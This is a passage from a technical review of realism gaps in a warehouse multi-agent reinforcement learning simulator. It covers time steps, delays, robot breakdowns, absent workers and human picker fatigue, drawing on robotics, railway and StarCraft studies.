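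The researchers then tested the method on seven small physical robots. They first retrained the network on 80 real runs, and its average error on 20 further runs was 9.3%. REMAP reduced the robots' combined travel time by 12.4% on an open floor, from 111.9 to 98.0 seconds, and by 4.2% in a layout with narrow passages. Each layout had only ten test problems, and times varied widely between them, so the exact savings are uncertain.

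A similar network could supply trip times to an abstract simulator during policy training. On a large warehouse map with 300 robots, ExecTimeNet takes about 0.3 seconds to make a prediction that takes SMART 27 seconds. With 50 robots, it takes about 36 milliseconds. The Dematic simulator takes roughly 21 milliseconds for a whole step with 24 workers, so a prediction at every step would slow training considerably but might still be practical. The network would also need new training data on how people walk and how long they take to load an item, because it has learned only how robots drive and turn.

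## Coarse time steps and simultaneous decisions

The phrase "time step" can refer to three different intervals. The *decision step* sets how often a policy may act, the *physics step* is the simulated time between position updates, and the *delay* is the time between observing a situation and acting on that observation. A physics engine may update positions many times between two decisions, and real robots always act on slightly old information. In version 1 of the Dematic and Edinburgh simulator, the physics step and the decision step both last five seconds, and there is no delay because the simulated clock stops while the policies compute.

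### Encounters between two updates

A worker covers 8.3 metres in the model, or 25 metres at full size, in each five-second step. This doesn't affect collision accuracy at present, because the simulator ignores collisions. But Krnjaic and colleagues plan to relax that assumption, and a check at the end of each step would detect very few collisions.

Suppose two workers collide when their centres come within a metre of each other, measured in the model. If they walk towards each other, the gap closes at 3.32 metres per second, so they are within a metre for 0.6 seconds. Checking for collisions every five seconds would miss 88% of these encounters, and 76% of those in which one worker walks past another who is standing still. If the workers shrink to a third of their size along with the building, these figures rise to 96% and 92%.

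A policy trained with collision checks only at each update would behave much as it does under the pass-through assumption, although its designers could truthfully say that the simulator detected collisions. They could shorten the physics step to 0.6 seconds, which would catch every head-on encounter at the one-metre distance, or check the whole path between updates, as the rule against swapping places does in grid path-finding.

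Position records from a real site have the same weakness. *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025) points out that infinitely many continuous motions can produce the same readings at the sampled times. Records taken every five seconds would not show whether a worker walked steadily or stopped to let a colleague pass and then hurried.

### Arriving in the middle of a step

If a worker that arrives mid-step must wait until the next step for a new destination, it loses an average of 2.5 seconds per trip, assuming arrivals are spread evenly over the step. A 30-metre trip takes 18 seconds at full size, so the wait adds 14%. At one-third scale, the same trip takes 6 seconds, so the wait adds 42%.

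The wait also hides differences in distance between destinations. Any trip of up to 8.3 metres in the model takes one step, so a shelf 1 metre away takes as long to reach as one 8 metres away (3 and 24 metres at full size). Training therefore does not reward choosing the nearer shelf, except through any effect on later trips. This may have added to the learned pickers' extra walking, though nobody has tested it.

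Krnjaic and colleagues do not say how the simulator handles a mid-step arrival, but their figures are consistent with some time being lost this way. At the full-size speed of 4.98 metres per second, the learned pickers needed about 462 seconds to walk 2,299 metres, but they were busy for 598 seconds. The extra time is 2.7 seconds for each of the 50 lines that a picker handled, close to the expected wait of 2.5 seconds. However, the same calculation gives 4.7 seconds for Follow Me and 5.6 for Pick, Don't Move, so the wait cannot explain all of the extra time.

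### The discount factor counts steps

Shortening the decision step without changing the discount factor also shortens the period over which future rewards substantially influence the policy. As a rule of thumb, this period is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps for a discount factor $\gamma$. With a factor of 0.99, it is 100 steps, which is 500 seconds with five-second steps but only 100 seconds with one-second steps.

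Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the conversion. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor per unit of time and $r$ is the reward per unit of time, a step of length $\delta t$ needs

$$\gamma_{\delta t} = \gamma^{\delta t}, \qquad r_{\delta t} = r\,\delta t$$

For a step one-fifth as long, 0.99 therefore becomes $0.99^{1/5}$, or about 0.998. An AGV in version 1 collected about 70 lines an hour, so an average order of five lines took it 257 seconds. The last column of the table shows how much of the delivery reward's value remains when the AGV starts such an order.

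| Decision step | Discount factor | Looks ahead | Value of the delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.99 | 500 seconds | 60% |
| 1 second | 0.99 | 100 seconds | 8% |
| 1 second | 0.998 | 500 seconds | 60% |

In the second row, the discount factor gives the AGV little incentive to finish its order. Anyone comparing that policy with the original might wrongly blame the shorter step.

The time penalty needs converting too. If version 1's penalty per step stayed the same but each step lasted one second, a wait of two seconds, rather than ten, would cancel the reward for a pick. The pick reward is given once per pick, so it should stay at 0.1.

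### Why shorter steps can make learning harder

Many learning algorithms estimate a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Tallec and colleagues show that this estimate becomes less useful as steps shrink. If an action lasts only $\delta t$, it can change the state and the reward only by an amount proportional to $\delta t$ before the policy acts again. So

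$$Q_{\delta t}(s,a) = V_{\delta t}(s) + \delta t\,A_{\delta t}(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the value of the state, whatever the action, and $A$ is the action's advantage per unit of time. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.5 per second. With one-second steps their Q-values differ by 0.5, but with steps of a tenth of a second they differ by 0.05. If the network's estimates are typically wrong by 0.1, it can rank the actions correctly in the first case but often not in the second. In the limit of continuous time, every action has the same Q-value.

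Tallec and colleagues tested the effect on simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and making jointed bodies walk. With shorter steps, DDPG, a standard Q-learning method for continuous actions, performed worse on two of the walking tasks and became more erratic on the pendulum. Their own method, which learns $A$ directly, was fairly stable on three of the five tasks and not clearly stable on a fourth. Noise obscured the results on the fifth.

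The problem is still open. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) also starts from the fact that the difference between actions shrinks as time steps get shorter, and adds that errors can then spread through more stages.

Once a policy has learned well, though, more frequent decisions usually help. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), agents' average distance from their targets increased with the time step in all three scenarios tested. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) separates the time step's effect on learning from its effect on control by training policies for a balancing task on coarsely sampled data and then running them at different rates. At the rate of the training data, neither ordinary Q-learning nor the paper's continuous-time method kept the system balanced. With decisions every 0.02 seconds and no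 retraining, the continuous-time policy kept it balanced for the full ten seconds in every trial. The system still fell after about 1.3 seconds under the Q-learning policy, which, unlike the continuous-time policy, had not learned to tell good actions from bad ones.

According to *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), frequent replanning limits the damage from a bad decision but makes it harder to work out which of many decisions led to a reward. When the replanning interval increased from 32 to 128 milliseconds, the paper's own method kept most of its performance, while the competing controllers lost more. How much a coarse step reduces performance therefore depends partly on the algorithm. Krnjaic and colleagues describe the drawback of their five-second step as minor but give no figure.

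Their algorithms are actor-critic methods of a kind that Tallec and colleagues did not test. Their workers also commit to a destination until they arrive, so each decision affects a whole trip however short the time step is, which keeps the differences between decisions from shrinking.

### What commitment prevents a policy from learning

Commitment also removes the choice to change course mid-trip, so a policy cannot learn to cancel a trip that has become pointless or to divert to a better pick.

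Suppose a picker sets off on a 40-second walk, and after 10 seconds a colleague loads the item. A picker who is committed to the trip walks for another 30 seconds and finds nothing to do. If this happens on one trip in five, it wastes an average of six seconds per trip. A policy trained this way may also avoid long, uncertain trips too often in a building where workers can turn back, because the simulated pickers had to finish every trip they started.

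Commitment also affects teammates. Each worker observes the others' target locations, and in the simulator a target reliably predicts where a colleague will be next, so an AGV can learn to plan around it. If pickers in the real building can change their minds, a target only suggests where a picker will go, and the AGV has no experience of handling that uncertainty.

As long as workers must reach one destination before choosing another, a shorter decision step can save little more than the wait for the next decision after they arrive. Krnjaic and colleagues name the decision interval as a limitation and report early work on shortening it with curriculum learning, in which training conditions change in stages. To benefit from mid-trip corrections, they would also have to let workers change destination during a trip. An 18-second trip would then need 18 consistent one-second decisions, and each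 would matter much less. Exploration would suffer too, because a picker that chose a random destination every second would mostly wander back and forth in the same aisle. Tallec and colleagues prove more generally that as steps shrink, independent random choices average out and the agent stops exploring.

### Choosing at the same moment

A coarse time step makes workers choose together when they would otherwise choose one after another. The eight learned pickers in version 1 completed about 1,120 lines an hour, or 1.6 per five-second step. If completions happened independently and at random, 46% of steps would contain two or more, compared with 4% if steps lasted one second.

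Two pickers that become free in the same step may select the same AGV, because neither can observe the other's new destination. In a real warehouse, a picker that finished two seconds after another could take the first one's choice into account. The coarse step may therefore have contributed to the races between pickers. Version 2's rule against two pickers choosing the same shelf prevents the conflict only if the simulator processes simultaneous choices one at a time.

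### Training robots that do not wait for each other

Many MARL algorithms assume that all agents act at the same time and choose their next actions only when every agent has finished. A real team that worked this way would have to wait for its slowest robot at each step, and one disconnected robot would stop the whole team. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration* (Yu, Yang et al., 2023) introduces ACE, a training method for robots that make decisions without waiting for one another.

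The task is to explore unknown rooms as quickly as possible. Each robot's policy selects a location, and a path planner supplies the moves and turns to get there, much as in the warehouse. ACE changes a standard algorithm, multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), in two main ways. First, each robot stores its own experience and adds up its rewards between its own decisions, so training doesn't require all the robots to finish together. Second, to imitate the irregular delays of real hardware, each robot in the grid simulator waits for a random three to five moves before choosing its next location.

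Without further training, Yu and colleagues then ran the policies on two wheeled robots on a floor of 15 by 15 cells. They tested ten random layouts five times each. All methods ran asynchronously, so the comparison with MAPPO concerns how the policies were trained.

| Method | Time to explore the floor |
|---|---|
| ACE | 25.61 seconds |
| MAPPO, trained synchronously | 28.48 seconds |
| Best conventional planner | 38.72 seconds |

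The 10% gain over MAPPO is one of the few physical-robot measurements of this assumption's effect, but asynchronous training may not account for all of it. In simulation on the same size of floor, ACE was also 12% faster than MAPPO when both teams had to wait for each other, so something else in the training, perhaps the random delays, must also have helped. Letting robots act without waiting sped up the synchronously trained policy by 11%, so much of the benefit is available without retraining. In the more realistic Habitat simulator, ACE took 127.6 seconds and MAPPO 133.2, a difference well within the variation between runs.

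The range of random delays used in training affects performance in difficult cases. When one of four simulated robots dropped out halfway, a team trained with delays of three to five moves needed 48.9 seconds, while a team trained with delays of one to ten moves needed 60.2 seconds. The wider range apparently added too much uncertainty to training.

Later work addresses how to assign credit when decisions overlap. *ToMacVF* (2025), for example, records when each robot's longer actions take place, so training can divide a team's reward among decisions that started and ended at different times.

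Late arrivals do less harm in exploration than in order picking. Two exploring robots do best by staying apart, so a late robot mostly delays itself, while a late picker also delays an AGV.

### Acting on old information

A real building does not pause while a policy computes. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) therefore argues that designers must specify what happens when no action is ready. A robot can carry out part of its last plan while the policy computes the next, as in *SmoothRL* (2026). Similarly, an AGV committed to a destination keeps driving until it arrives, but then it has to stand still until its next action is ready.

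Computing a destination takes little time compared with a trip; Yu and colleagues allowed 0.1 seconds for it in their simulations. Late messages from teammates are likely to matter more. A worker's target changes about once per trip, so if trips take 18 seconds and messages arrive two seconds late, its teammates have the wrong target for it about 11% of the time. With the six-second trips of the scaled-down building, the figure would be 33%.

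*Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which information about each teammate has its own delay, so a single observation mixes positions from different moments. Policies trained without delays did steadily worse as delays grew. Training with delays was not enough to fix this. Policies trained that way almost never won in two battle scenarios from the video game *StarCraft*, and in other tests they did poorly when delays were shorter than in training. Adding a network that reconstructs the current situation from past observations and actions greatly improved results. On some simpler tasks, the policies then matched those that had no delay.

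Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, leave the trained policy unchanged. Their software predicts where each teammate has moved since its last message, corrects the prediction when a new message arrives, and passes the result to the policy as if it were current. In a simulated walking task where several agents control one body, the policy failed at even the smallest delay without the software, but with it kept the body walking across a much wider range of delays. The method needs time-stamped messages that arrive in order and, like Fu and colleagues' method, has been tested only in simulation.

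Such predictions work best when motion is regular. Mednikov and Gal found larger errors in tasks where agents pursue a target or divide up landmarks, because an agent's next move then depends on its intentions. Warehouse software faces the same difficulty at the end of every trip. It could estimate how far along an aisle a picker has walked, but not which AGV the picker has just decided to serve.

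## Fixed teams without breakdowns or absences

In the first two versions of the Dematic and Edinburgh paper, the team is fixed and no worker breaks down. A policy trained this way is not trained to work short-handed, and its neural network is sized for exactly the number of workers used in training.

The assumption of a fixed team conflicts with one of the project's arguments. Krnjaic and colleagues write that a warehouse with robot-assisted picking can adapt to demand by changing the number of AGVs and pickers. They also cite changing labour conditions as a reason to prefer learned policies over hand-written rules.

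### A network with 24 places

In the large layout, the current and target locations of the 8 pickers and 16 AGVs take up 48 entries in each worker's observation. The manager's network has a separate output, or *head*, for each worker, which selects one of the 22 zones. A ninth picker would add two entries and require a 25th head. The trained network has no weights for the new entries or the new head, so someone would have to enlarge it and train it further.

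When a worker is absent, the network still expects that worker's two locations, so the software has to supply something. The last known location may belong to a picker who has gone home, and zero may be the code for a real shelf. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) replace a failed agent's observations with a constant. They also give its teammates a status signal that shows whether an agent is working, failed or out of communication range.

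The published observations for the Dematic simulator contain no such signal. Its worker networks have two fully connected layers and apparently no memory of earlier observations. If each decision depends only on the current observation, an AGV that has permanently stopped looks the same as one in the middle of a trip.

### How often everyone is at work

If each of $n$ workers is available a fraction $a$ of the time, independently of the others, the whole team is present a fraction $a^n$ of the time. With 24 workers at 98%, this is 62%. Eight pickers at 95% are all present 66% of the time, and adding 16 AGVs at 98% lowers this to 48%. These availabilities are illustrative, since Krnjaic and colleagues give none, but at similar rates a policy could easily run half the time in conditions that were absent from its training.

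Ordinary breaks have a similar effect. If each of the eight pickers takes one half-hour break in an eight-hour shift and no two breaks overlap, the team is one picker short for half the shift. Real absences cluster, because illness spreads and a power cut stops many robots at once. For the same average availability, clustered absences make a full team more common but shortages more severe.

If pickers are the bottleneck, losing one of eight could reduce the pick rate by about 12.5%, even under a perfect policy. That is slightly more than the best learned policy's 11.4% lead over Follow Me in the large layout, as reported in the August 2024 version of the paper. An absence would slow both controllers, but not necessarily by the same amount. Pick, Don't Move may slow the most, because one zone would have no picker until someone redrew the zones.

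### Waiting for someone who will not come

The Dematic simulator does not let two pickers choose the same shelf, which works well when every picker arrives. But if a picker leaves for a break on the way to an AGV and the software still records the trip as active, no other picker can choose that shelf, and the AGV waits until someone cancels the trip. This failure is inferred from the published rules rather than taken from a reported test.

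In one experiment, a trained agent left its disabled partner's work undone. In *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave two agents 20 steps to touch two buttons on a 10 × 10 grid. The agents lost 1 point per step and gained 5 for each button, and each observed only its own location. The researchers trained them with QMIX, a standard algorithm for teams with a common reward, and then disabled one. The other touched the nearer button and then wandered without trying the second. Its partner had always handled that button during training, so the policy had probably learned little about what to do after touching the first.

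After training that included crashes, the remaining agent touched both buttons. It could not observe that its partner had stopped, so it must have learned to continue to the second button whether or not its partner was still working. This habit does no harm in the experiment, because the episode ends as soon as the agents have touched both buttons. In a warehouse, a robot that went to check whether a colleague needed cover would often make an unnecessary trip, so its policy needs information about who is absent.

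A broken AGV may also block an aisle. To reproduce this, the Dematic simulator would have to model breakdowns and prevent workers from passing through each other. With breakdowns alone, a stopped AGV would only reduce the number of AGVs at work.

### Trains that break down

Flatland, a railway simulator, includes breakdowns and blocking. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a simplified grid for testing ways to reschedule trains after disruptions. Swiss Federal Railways, which runs more than 10,000 trains a day, helped develop it. Each cell holds one train, and trains can reverse only at dead ends, so two trains that meet head-on on a single track block each other permanently. Trains can also have different speeds.

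*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest in which each train was expected to malfunction up to once every 250 steps. Each malfunction lasted 20 to 50 steps. At the highest rate, a train was out of action about an eighth of the time, so its availability was well below the 98% assumed above for AGVs.

| Team | Method | Trains that arrived | Environments attempted |
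|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Learning | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Learning | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learning | 66.4% | 230 |

The environments became harder as the contest went on, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The planner still did best by a wide margin, although its initial routes assumed that no train would break down. When one did, the software made other trains wait to preserve the planned order at each location, much as an execution layer does for robots. It then replanned routes for trains due to use the same switches later. This replanning raised the planner's score only from 289.1 to 291.9, so most of its advantage did not come from replanning.

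This success suggests that a controller can cope with short breakdowns without having planned for them. But Flatland provides the length of each repair, and the train always returns to service. Warehouse software seldom has such exact information about a broken robot, and a picker who goes home ill does not return that day.

The three learning teams all limited how many trains could be on the map at once. JBR_HSE, for example, trained a separate network to estimate each train's chance of arriving and held back trains with a low chance. With fewer trains on the map, a breakdown can trap fewer of them. Laurent and colleagues note that a single deadlock can lead to others.

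In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to decide when trains depart and another to route them. They tested the two together with 7 to 80 trains, running 50 episodes per fleet size. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, on average no more than four ended in deadlock, and many of the others never departed. When the researchers replaced the departure policy with a simple rule, results stayed about the same with up to 10 trains but became much worse in heavy traffic.

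The larger fleets did not have more breakdowns, because the malfunction probability fell from 1 in 540 with 7 trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. If these are probabilities per train per step, as in the contest, the smallest fleet had a malfunction about every 77 steps and the others had one every 90. The study therefore tests heavier traffic but not the more frequent breakdowns a warehouse would have if it bought more AGVs of the same kind. It also assumes no shortage of staff or trains.

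The study's results on speed show that dropping a single assumption can make a simulator more realistic but its task easier. Castagna and colleagues found that mixed speeds eased congestion, although the contest's documentation had presented them as an added difficulty. About 46 of 80 trains were active at the peak, compared with 64 when all trains moved at the same speed. Slower trains made episodes longer, which spread the traffic out. Two existing methods did worse at constant speed than in their original papers, which had used mixed speeds.

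### Training with faulty teammates

Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of crashes in battles from *StarCraft II*. Each agent had a fixed chance of crashing at the start of a battle, and a crashed agent acted at random until the end. They compared ordinary QMIX with a version trained with crashes, in which the crash rate rose when the team did well and fell when it did badly. The table gives average win rates over five training runs.

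| Battle | No crashes in training, tested at 1% | No crashes in training, tested at 10% | Crashes in training, tested at 1% | Crashes in training, tested at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | 67.0% | 56.9% | 88.6% | 79.2% |
| 8 against 8, equal teams | 85.3% | 43.6% | 88.0% | 51.7% |
| 8 against 5 | 94.1% | 71.6% | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 8 against 8, stronger team | 88.6% | 68.6% | 93.9% | 71.3% |

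In the battle between equal teams, eight agents with a 10% crash rate are all working 43% of the time, which almost exactly matches the win rate of the team trained without crashes. At a 5% crash rate, all eight are working 66% of the time, and the win rate was 64.8%. The team may therefore have won nearly every battle at full strength and lost nearly all the rest. Training with crashes helped only modestly, perhaps because a team that loses a member to a crash has little chance against an equal opponent.

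The largest improvement, in the first row, is uncertain because results from training without crashes varied widely between runs. The researchers also tuned the settings of their own method, but even the worst setting they report for that battle gave a 65.0% win rate at the 10% crash rate, compared with 56.9% for ordinary training.

Some crashed agents disrupted teammates that were working normally. In another case, agents had learned only to attack continuously, because that was enough to win with a full team. With fewer agents, they needed some to distract the enemy while the others concentrated their fire. Similarly, a warehouse policy trained with plenty of pickers could fail to learn which AGVs to serve first when pickers are scarce.

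Training with crashes does not always help. In the 8-against-5 battle, training with a constant 1% crash rate reduced the win rate from 94.1% to 86.9% in tests with the same crash rate.

In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train agents alongside a separate program that learns which agent to disable and when. The program is penalised for each fault so that it concentrates on moments when a fault does the most harm. In a traffic task, it learned to cause faults mainly at junctions and where vehicles enter or leave.

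Adding this program to QMIX improved final performance under faults by 114.9% with three marines in *StarCraft* and by 9.3% with eight. Mguni and colleagues argue that a single failure disrupts a small team more, which would make the method more relevant to a site with 4 pickers than to one with 40. Each result averages the best checkpoints from only three training runs.

The method also outperformed EIR, an existing method for training with unreliable teammates, in tests where any agent could fail at any moment, a condition absent from training. The two methods performed about equally when only one fixed agent could fail. Faults that can affect a different agent at each time step resemble brief control errors more than a picker's absence for a whole shift.

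### Networks for teams of any size

*Attention* allows a network to process any number of workers. It gives each worker a weight and combines their descriptions into one list of numbers. If $e_j$ is the encoded description of worker $j$, the result for worker $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} W_v e_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((W_q e_i)^{\top} W_k e_j\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} \exp\left((W_q e_i)^{\top} W_k e_r\right)}$$

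The learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the same for every worker, so the attention sums can have 23 or 25 terms instead of 24. Graph networks also allow the number of workers to vary, because they combine messages from each worker's neighbours. The manager's outputs need a similar change. One shared network could choose a zone for each worker in turn, replacing the separate output heads.

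Attention weights add up to 1, so eight identical waiting AGVs produce the same result as four. If the number of workers matters, the network has to receive it separately. Castagna and colleagues' departure policy takes an average over active trains, which has the same limitation, but they also give it the total number of trains and how full the map is. They trained this policy with 10, 20 and 50 trains and then ran it with up to 80. The routing policy considers only one train and up to two others that may get in its way, so its input does not grow with the fleet.

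A network that accepts newcomers may still cooperate badly with them. In research on *open ad hoc teamwork*, an agent's partners join and leave during a task and may be unfamiliar, as a temporary picker would be. Zhao and colleagues tested an easier case, because the agents that kept working had all trained together.

### What masking absent workers leaves unsolved

A simpler option is to build a network with spare places and *mask* the empty ones, so that they don't affect the calculation. Castagna and colleagues do this for trains that are not active. Masking keeps outdated data about an absent worker out of the decision, and the manager's choices for that worker have no effect. But a network with 30 places cannot take a 31st worker, and masking works only once the software has registered the absence.

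Training with a fixed team also does not teach the remaining workers what to do when others are missing. With 24 workers, there are 24 ways to be one short and 276 ways to be two short, and each requires a different reallocation of work. Shi and colleagues point out that this unbalances the training data, because situations before a fault are much alike while those after it vary greatly. Their method therefore trains more often on the examples that the network handles worst.

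A picker who has gone home and an AGV that has broken down in an aisle need different treatment. Masking the picker completely is sensible, but masking the AGV would remove it from the observations while it still blocks the aisle. The AGV may also be carrying part of an order, and someone has to decide whether to retrieve those items or pick the whole order again.

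## Human workers who never tire, learn or deviate

Even when every picker is at work, people pick at different speeds, and each person's speed changes during a shift and over a season. The first two versions of the Dematic and Edinburgh paper leave this out. Their simulated pickers go wherever the policy sends them and never slow down. A more realistic model of the time that picker $i$ needs for one order-line is

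$$t_i = \frac{d}{v_i} + h_i + w_i$$

where $d$ is the distance, $v_i$ the walking speed, $h_i$ the handling time, and $w_i$ the time the person spends on anything else first, such as answering a colleague or taking a detour. The simulator gives everyone the same $v$ and sets $h$ and $w$ to zero. In a real warehouse all three depend on the person, and they may also depend on what the policy has already asked that person to do.

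### Unequal and inexperienced pickers

Suppose two pickers share 100 order-lines, and one needs 40 seconds per line while the other needs 60. If each gets 50 lines, the slower picker finishes after 3,000 seconds. If the faster picker gets 60 lines and the slower one 40, both finish after 2,400 seconds, so the equal split takes 25% longer. The loss should be smaller under a policy that assigns one trip at a time, because the faster picker becomes free sooner and takes more lines. Such a policy still can't reserve urgent or distant picks for the faster person, because the published observations include each worker's location and destination but not their pace.

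Field studies do allow for differences between workers. Koreis and Klumpp (2026), in *Side by Side or "Get Out of My Way!"*, analysed 490,398 picks from eight months at a German retailer's warehouse, using a statistical model that separates differences between pickers from the effects of crowding. Some pickers worked with an automated guided vehicle (AGV), while others steered their own trucks in the same aisles. Pickers took longer when they got in each other's way, but an AGV reduced this delay by 3.4% when two people needed the same location and by 2.1% when they were at different locations in the same aisle. Koreis and Klumpp suggest that people hesitate less near an AGV because its movements are predictable, which would mean that a picker's pace depends partly on how the robots drive.

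An earlier study, *Together, we travel* (Koreis, Loske and Klumpp, 2023), found a larger benefit from robots. It used records of about 2.1 million visits to storage locations, 57,239 of them by pickers with a truck that followed them automatically. The truck reduced picking time by up to 33.57%, but by less for heavy products, dense picks and long distances. A simulator with instant loading and one walking speed cannot represent these effects.

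Pickers also improve with practice. A common rule for repetitive work is that the time per unit falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units completed doubles. The time for the $n$th unit is then

$$T_n = T_1\, n^{-b}$$

As an illustration, if picking time falls by 5% with each doubling of experience, $b$ is about 0.074. A new picker who handles 400 lines a day and needs 60 seconds per line at the end of the first day would then need about 48 seconds at the end of the twentieth. A warehouse that hires temporary staff before the holidays has both new and experienced pickers, and the best assignment of work may change between the first week and the fourth.

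Some studies of order picking model changes in the orders rather than in the workers. *Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (2023) models a mixed team of human and AGV workers who receive orders at random times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Order Picking in Warehouse Operations* (2024) recommends training at one of three order rates, depending on how busy the site is. A site could similarly train separate policies for experienced and inexperienced teams.

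### How a policy changes the pace it relies on

A policy that makes people walk further may also make them slower. Suppose a picker loses a fraction $k$ of their current pace for every kilometre that a fresh picker would have walked by then, and that a fresh picker would walk $s$ kilometres an hour under the policy. After $t$ hours, the picker's pace relative to the start of the shift is

$$p(t) = e^{-kst}$$

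The policy determines $s$, so it also determines how fast the pace falls. A simulator with a constant pace sets $k$ to zero.

Krnjaic and colleagues' results for their large layout give a rough idea of $s$. With walks at full length and ten seconds of handling per line, a fresh picker would walk about 17.6 kilometres in eight hours under the best learned policy, 11.4 under Follow Me and 7.4 under Pick, Don't Move. With an illustrative $k$ of 1% per kilometre, pickers would end the shift at 84% of their starting pace under the learned policy and 89% under Follow Me.

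If pickers are the bottleneck, this reduces the learned policy's average lead over Follow Me across the shift from 9.9% to 6.6%. $k$ would have to be about 3.3% to remove the lead, and the learned policy's pickers would then slow to 56% of their starting pace. So fatigue from walking would probably narrow the gap in this layout without reversing the ranking.

The formula leaves out recovery, however, and the best learned policy gives pickers less time to rest. They were idle for 37% of the episode, compared with 51% under Follow Me. Fatigue might therefore reduce the lead by more than this estimate.

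A model with recovery can also change how a designer organises the work. *Deploying pickers and robots in cobot-based collaborative order picking systems* (2025) combines a queueing model with a model of fatigue and recovery, and checks both by simulation. It compares a system where one robot visits several pickers with one where one picker serves several robots. Dividing the work into suitable zones can reduce both fatigue and the time an order takes in the first system, but it doesn't shorten that time in the second. A model without fatigue could show only the effect on time.

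### Leading or following the robot

In the Dematic and Edinburgh design, software decides where both the picker and the AGV go. Simulated pickers work at the same pace whoever decides where they go, but real pickers may not.

Researchers at Rotterdam School of Management compared pickers leading a robot with pickers following one in a laboratory warehouse. In many cases pickers were more productive when they led, though the difference depended on their personality. MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) reports that leading raised productivity by 8.3% and attributes the gain to motivation, because pickers had more control over their work. Pickers who followed the robot were more accurate, so the better arrangement also depends on how much accuracy matters.

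The 8.3% is not far below the 11.4% by which the best learned policy beats Follow Me in the large layout, which suggests that people's reaction to being directed could matter about as much as the choice of controller. One figure should not be subtracted from the other, though, because the picker and robot travelled together in the laboratory, whereas the learned policy sends them to meet at shelves.

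*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (2024) proposes a framework in which the robot monitors a person's performance and preferences and gradually takes on more or less of the decision-making. A policy would need training that includes changes in performance and preferences to learn how to respond to them.

### People who leave the planned route

Real pickers sometimes go somewhere unexpected, perhaps to pick up a fallen item or help a colleague. In *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems*, Petković, Hvězda and colleagues (2020) added such deviations to a simulator where robots carry storage racks and people walk among them to pick goods or do maintenance.

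The software gives each person a route and allows for some natural sway in walking. If the person stays outside the allowed area for four updates in a row, the software treats this as a deviation. It then estimates where the person is going by checking which possible destinations they are getting closer to, and plans new routes for the robots.

People's walking speeds also vary, so the planner reserves each point on a person's route from the earliest time they could arrive to the latest time they could leave. If someone walks at 1 to 1.6 metres per second, their possible arrival times span 6 seconds at a point 16 metres away and 30 seconds at 80 metres. Robots have to stay away for the whole reserved period, so uncertainty about one person's speed can delay a large part of the fleet.

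Petković and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives. One made no predictions and planned new routes only when a person came close enough to make a robot stop. The other assumed that the person would keep walking at a constant speed and turn as little as possible. The table gives averages over ten simulations of 750 seconds each.

| | No prediction | Constant-speed prediction | Destination prediction |
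|---|---|---|---|
| One person: total deliveries | 67.3 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| One person: deliveries by the person | 9.4 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| One person: encounters with robots per minute | 5.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Three people: total deliveries | 51.5 | 36.1 | 66.6 |
| Three people: deliveries by people | 3.0 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Three people: encounters with robots per minute | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With three people, the constant-speed prediction reduced total deliveries by 30% compared with making no prediction. A poor model of a person can therefore be worse than no model, at least in this system, which interrupts every robot when it receives a predicted deviation. The destination prediction raised deliveries by people from 3.0 to 9.2 and total deliveries by 29%.

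The people and their deviations were simulated, and the controller was a planner rather than a learned policy. When the planner made no predictions, encounters were also far rarer with three people than with one, which is puzzling. The results are evidence that deviations can disrupt a fleet, but weaker evidence of how much they would disrupt a real one.

### Robots that slow down near people

Robots have to slow down or stop when people come close. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One protective method it covers is monitoring the distance to a person and adjusting the robot's speed. Driverless warehouse trucks come mainly under a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, which also covers detecting people in the vehicle's path.

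The required distance can be long because the person may keep walking while the robot brakes. An AGV that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared takes 1.7 seconds to stop and covers 1.4 metres. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.7 metres in that time, so the AGV has to react when the person is about 4.1 metres away.

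An AGV also has to approach a picker to receive an item. If it drove the last four metres at 0.3 metres per second instead of 1.5, each meeting would take almost 11 seconds longer. The Dematic simulator doesn't include this delay. Adding it could hurt Follow Me more than the learned policies, because under Follow Me the AGVs stay near a person for most of their trip, and a speed limit below walking pace would slow the whole group.

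### Training with an imitation of a person

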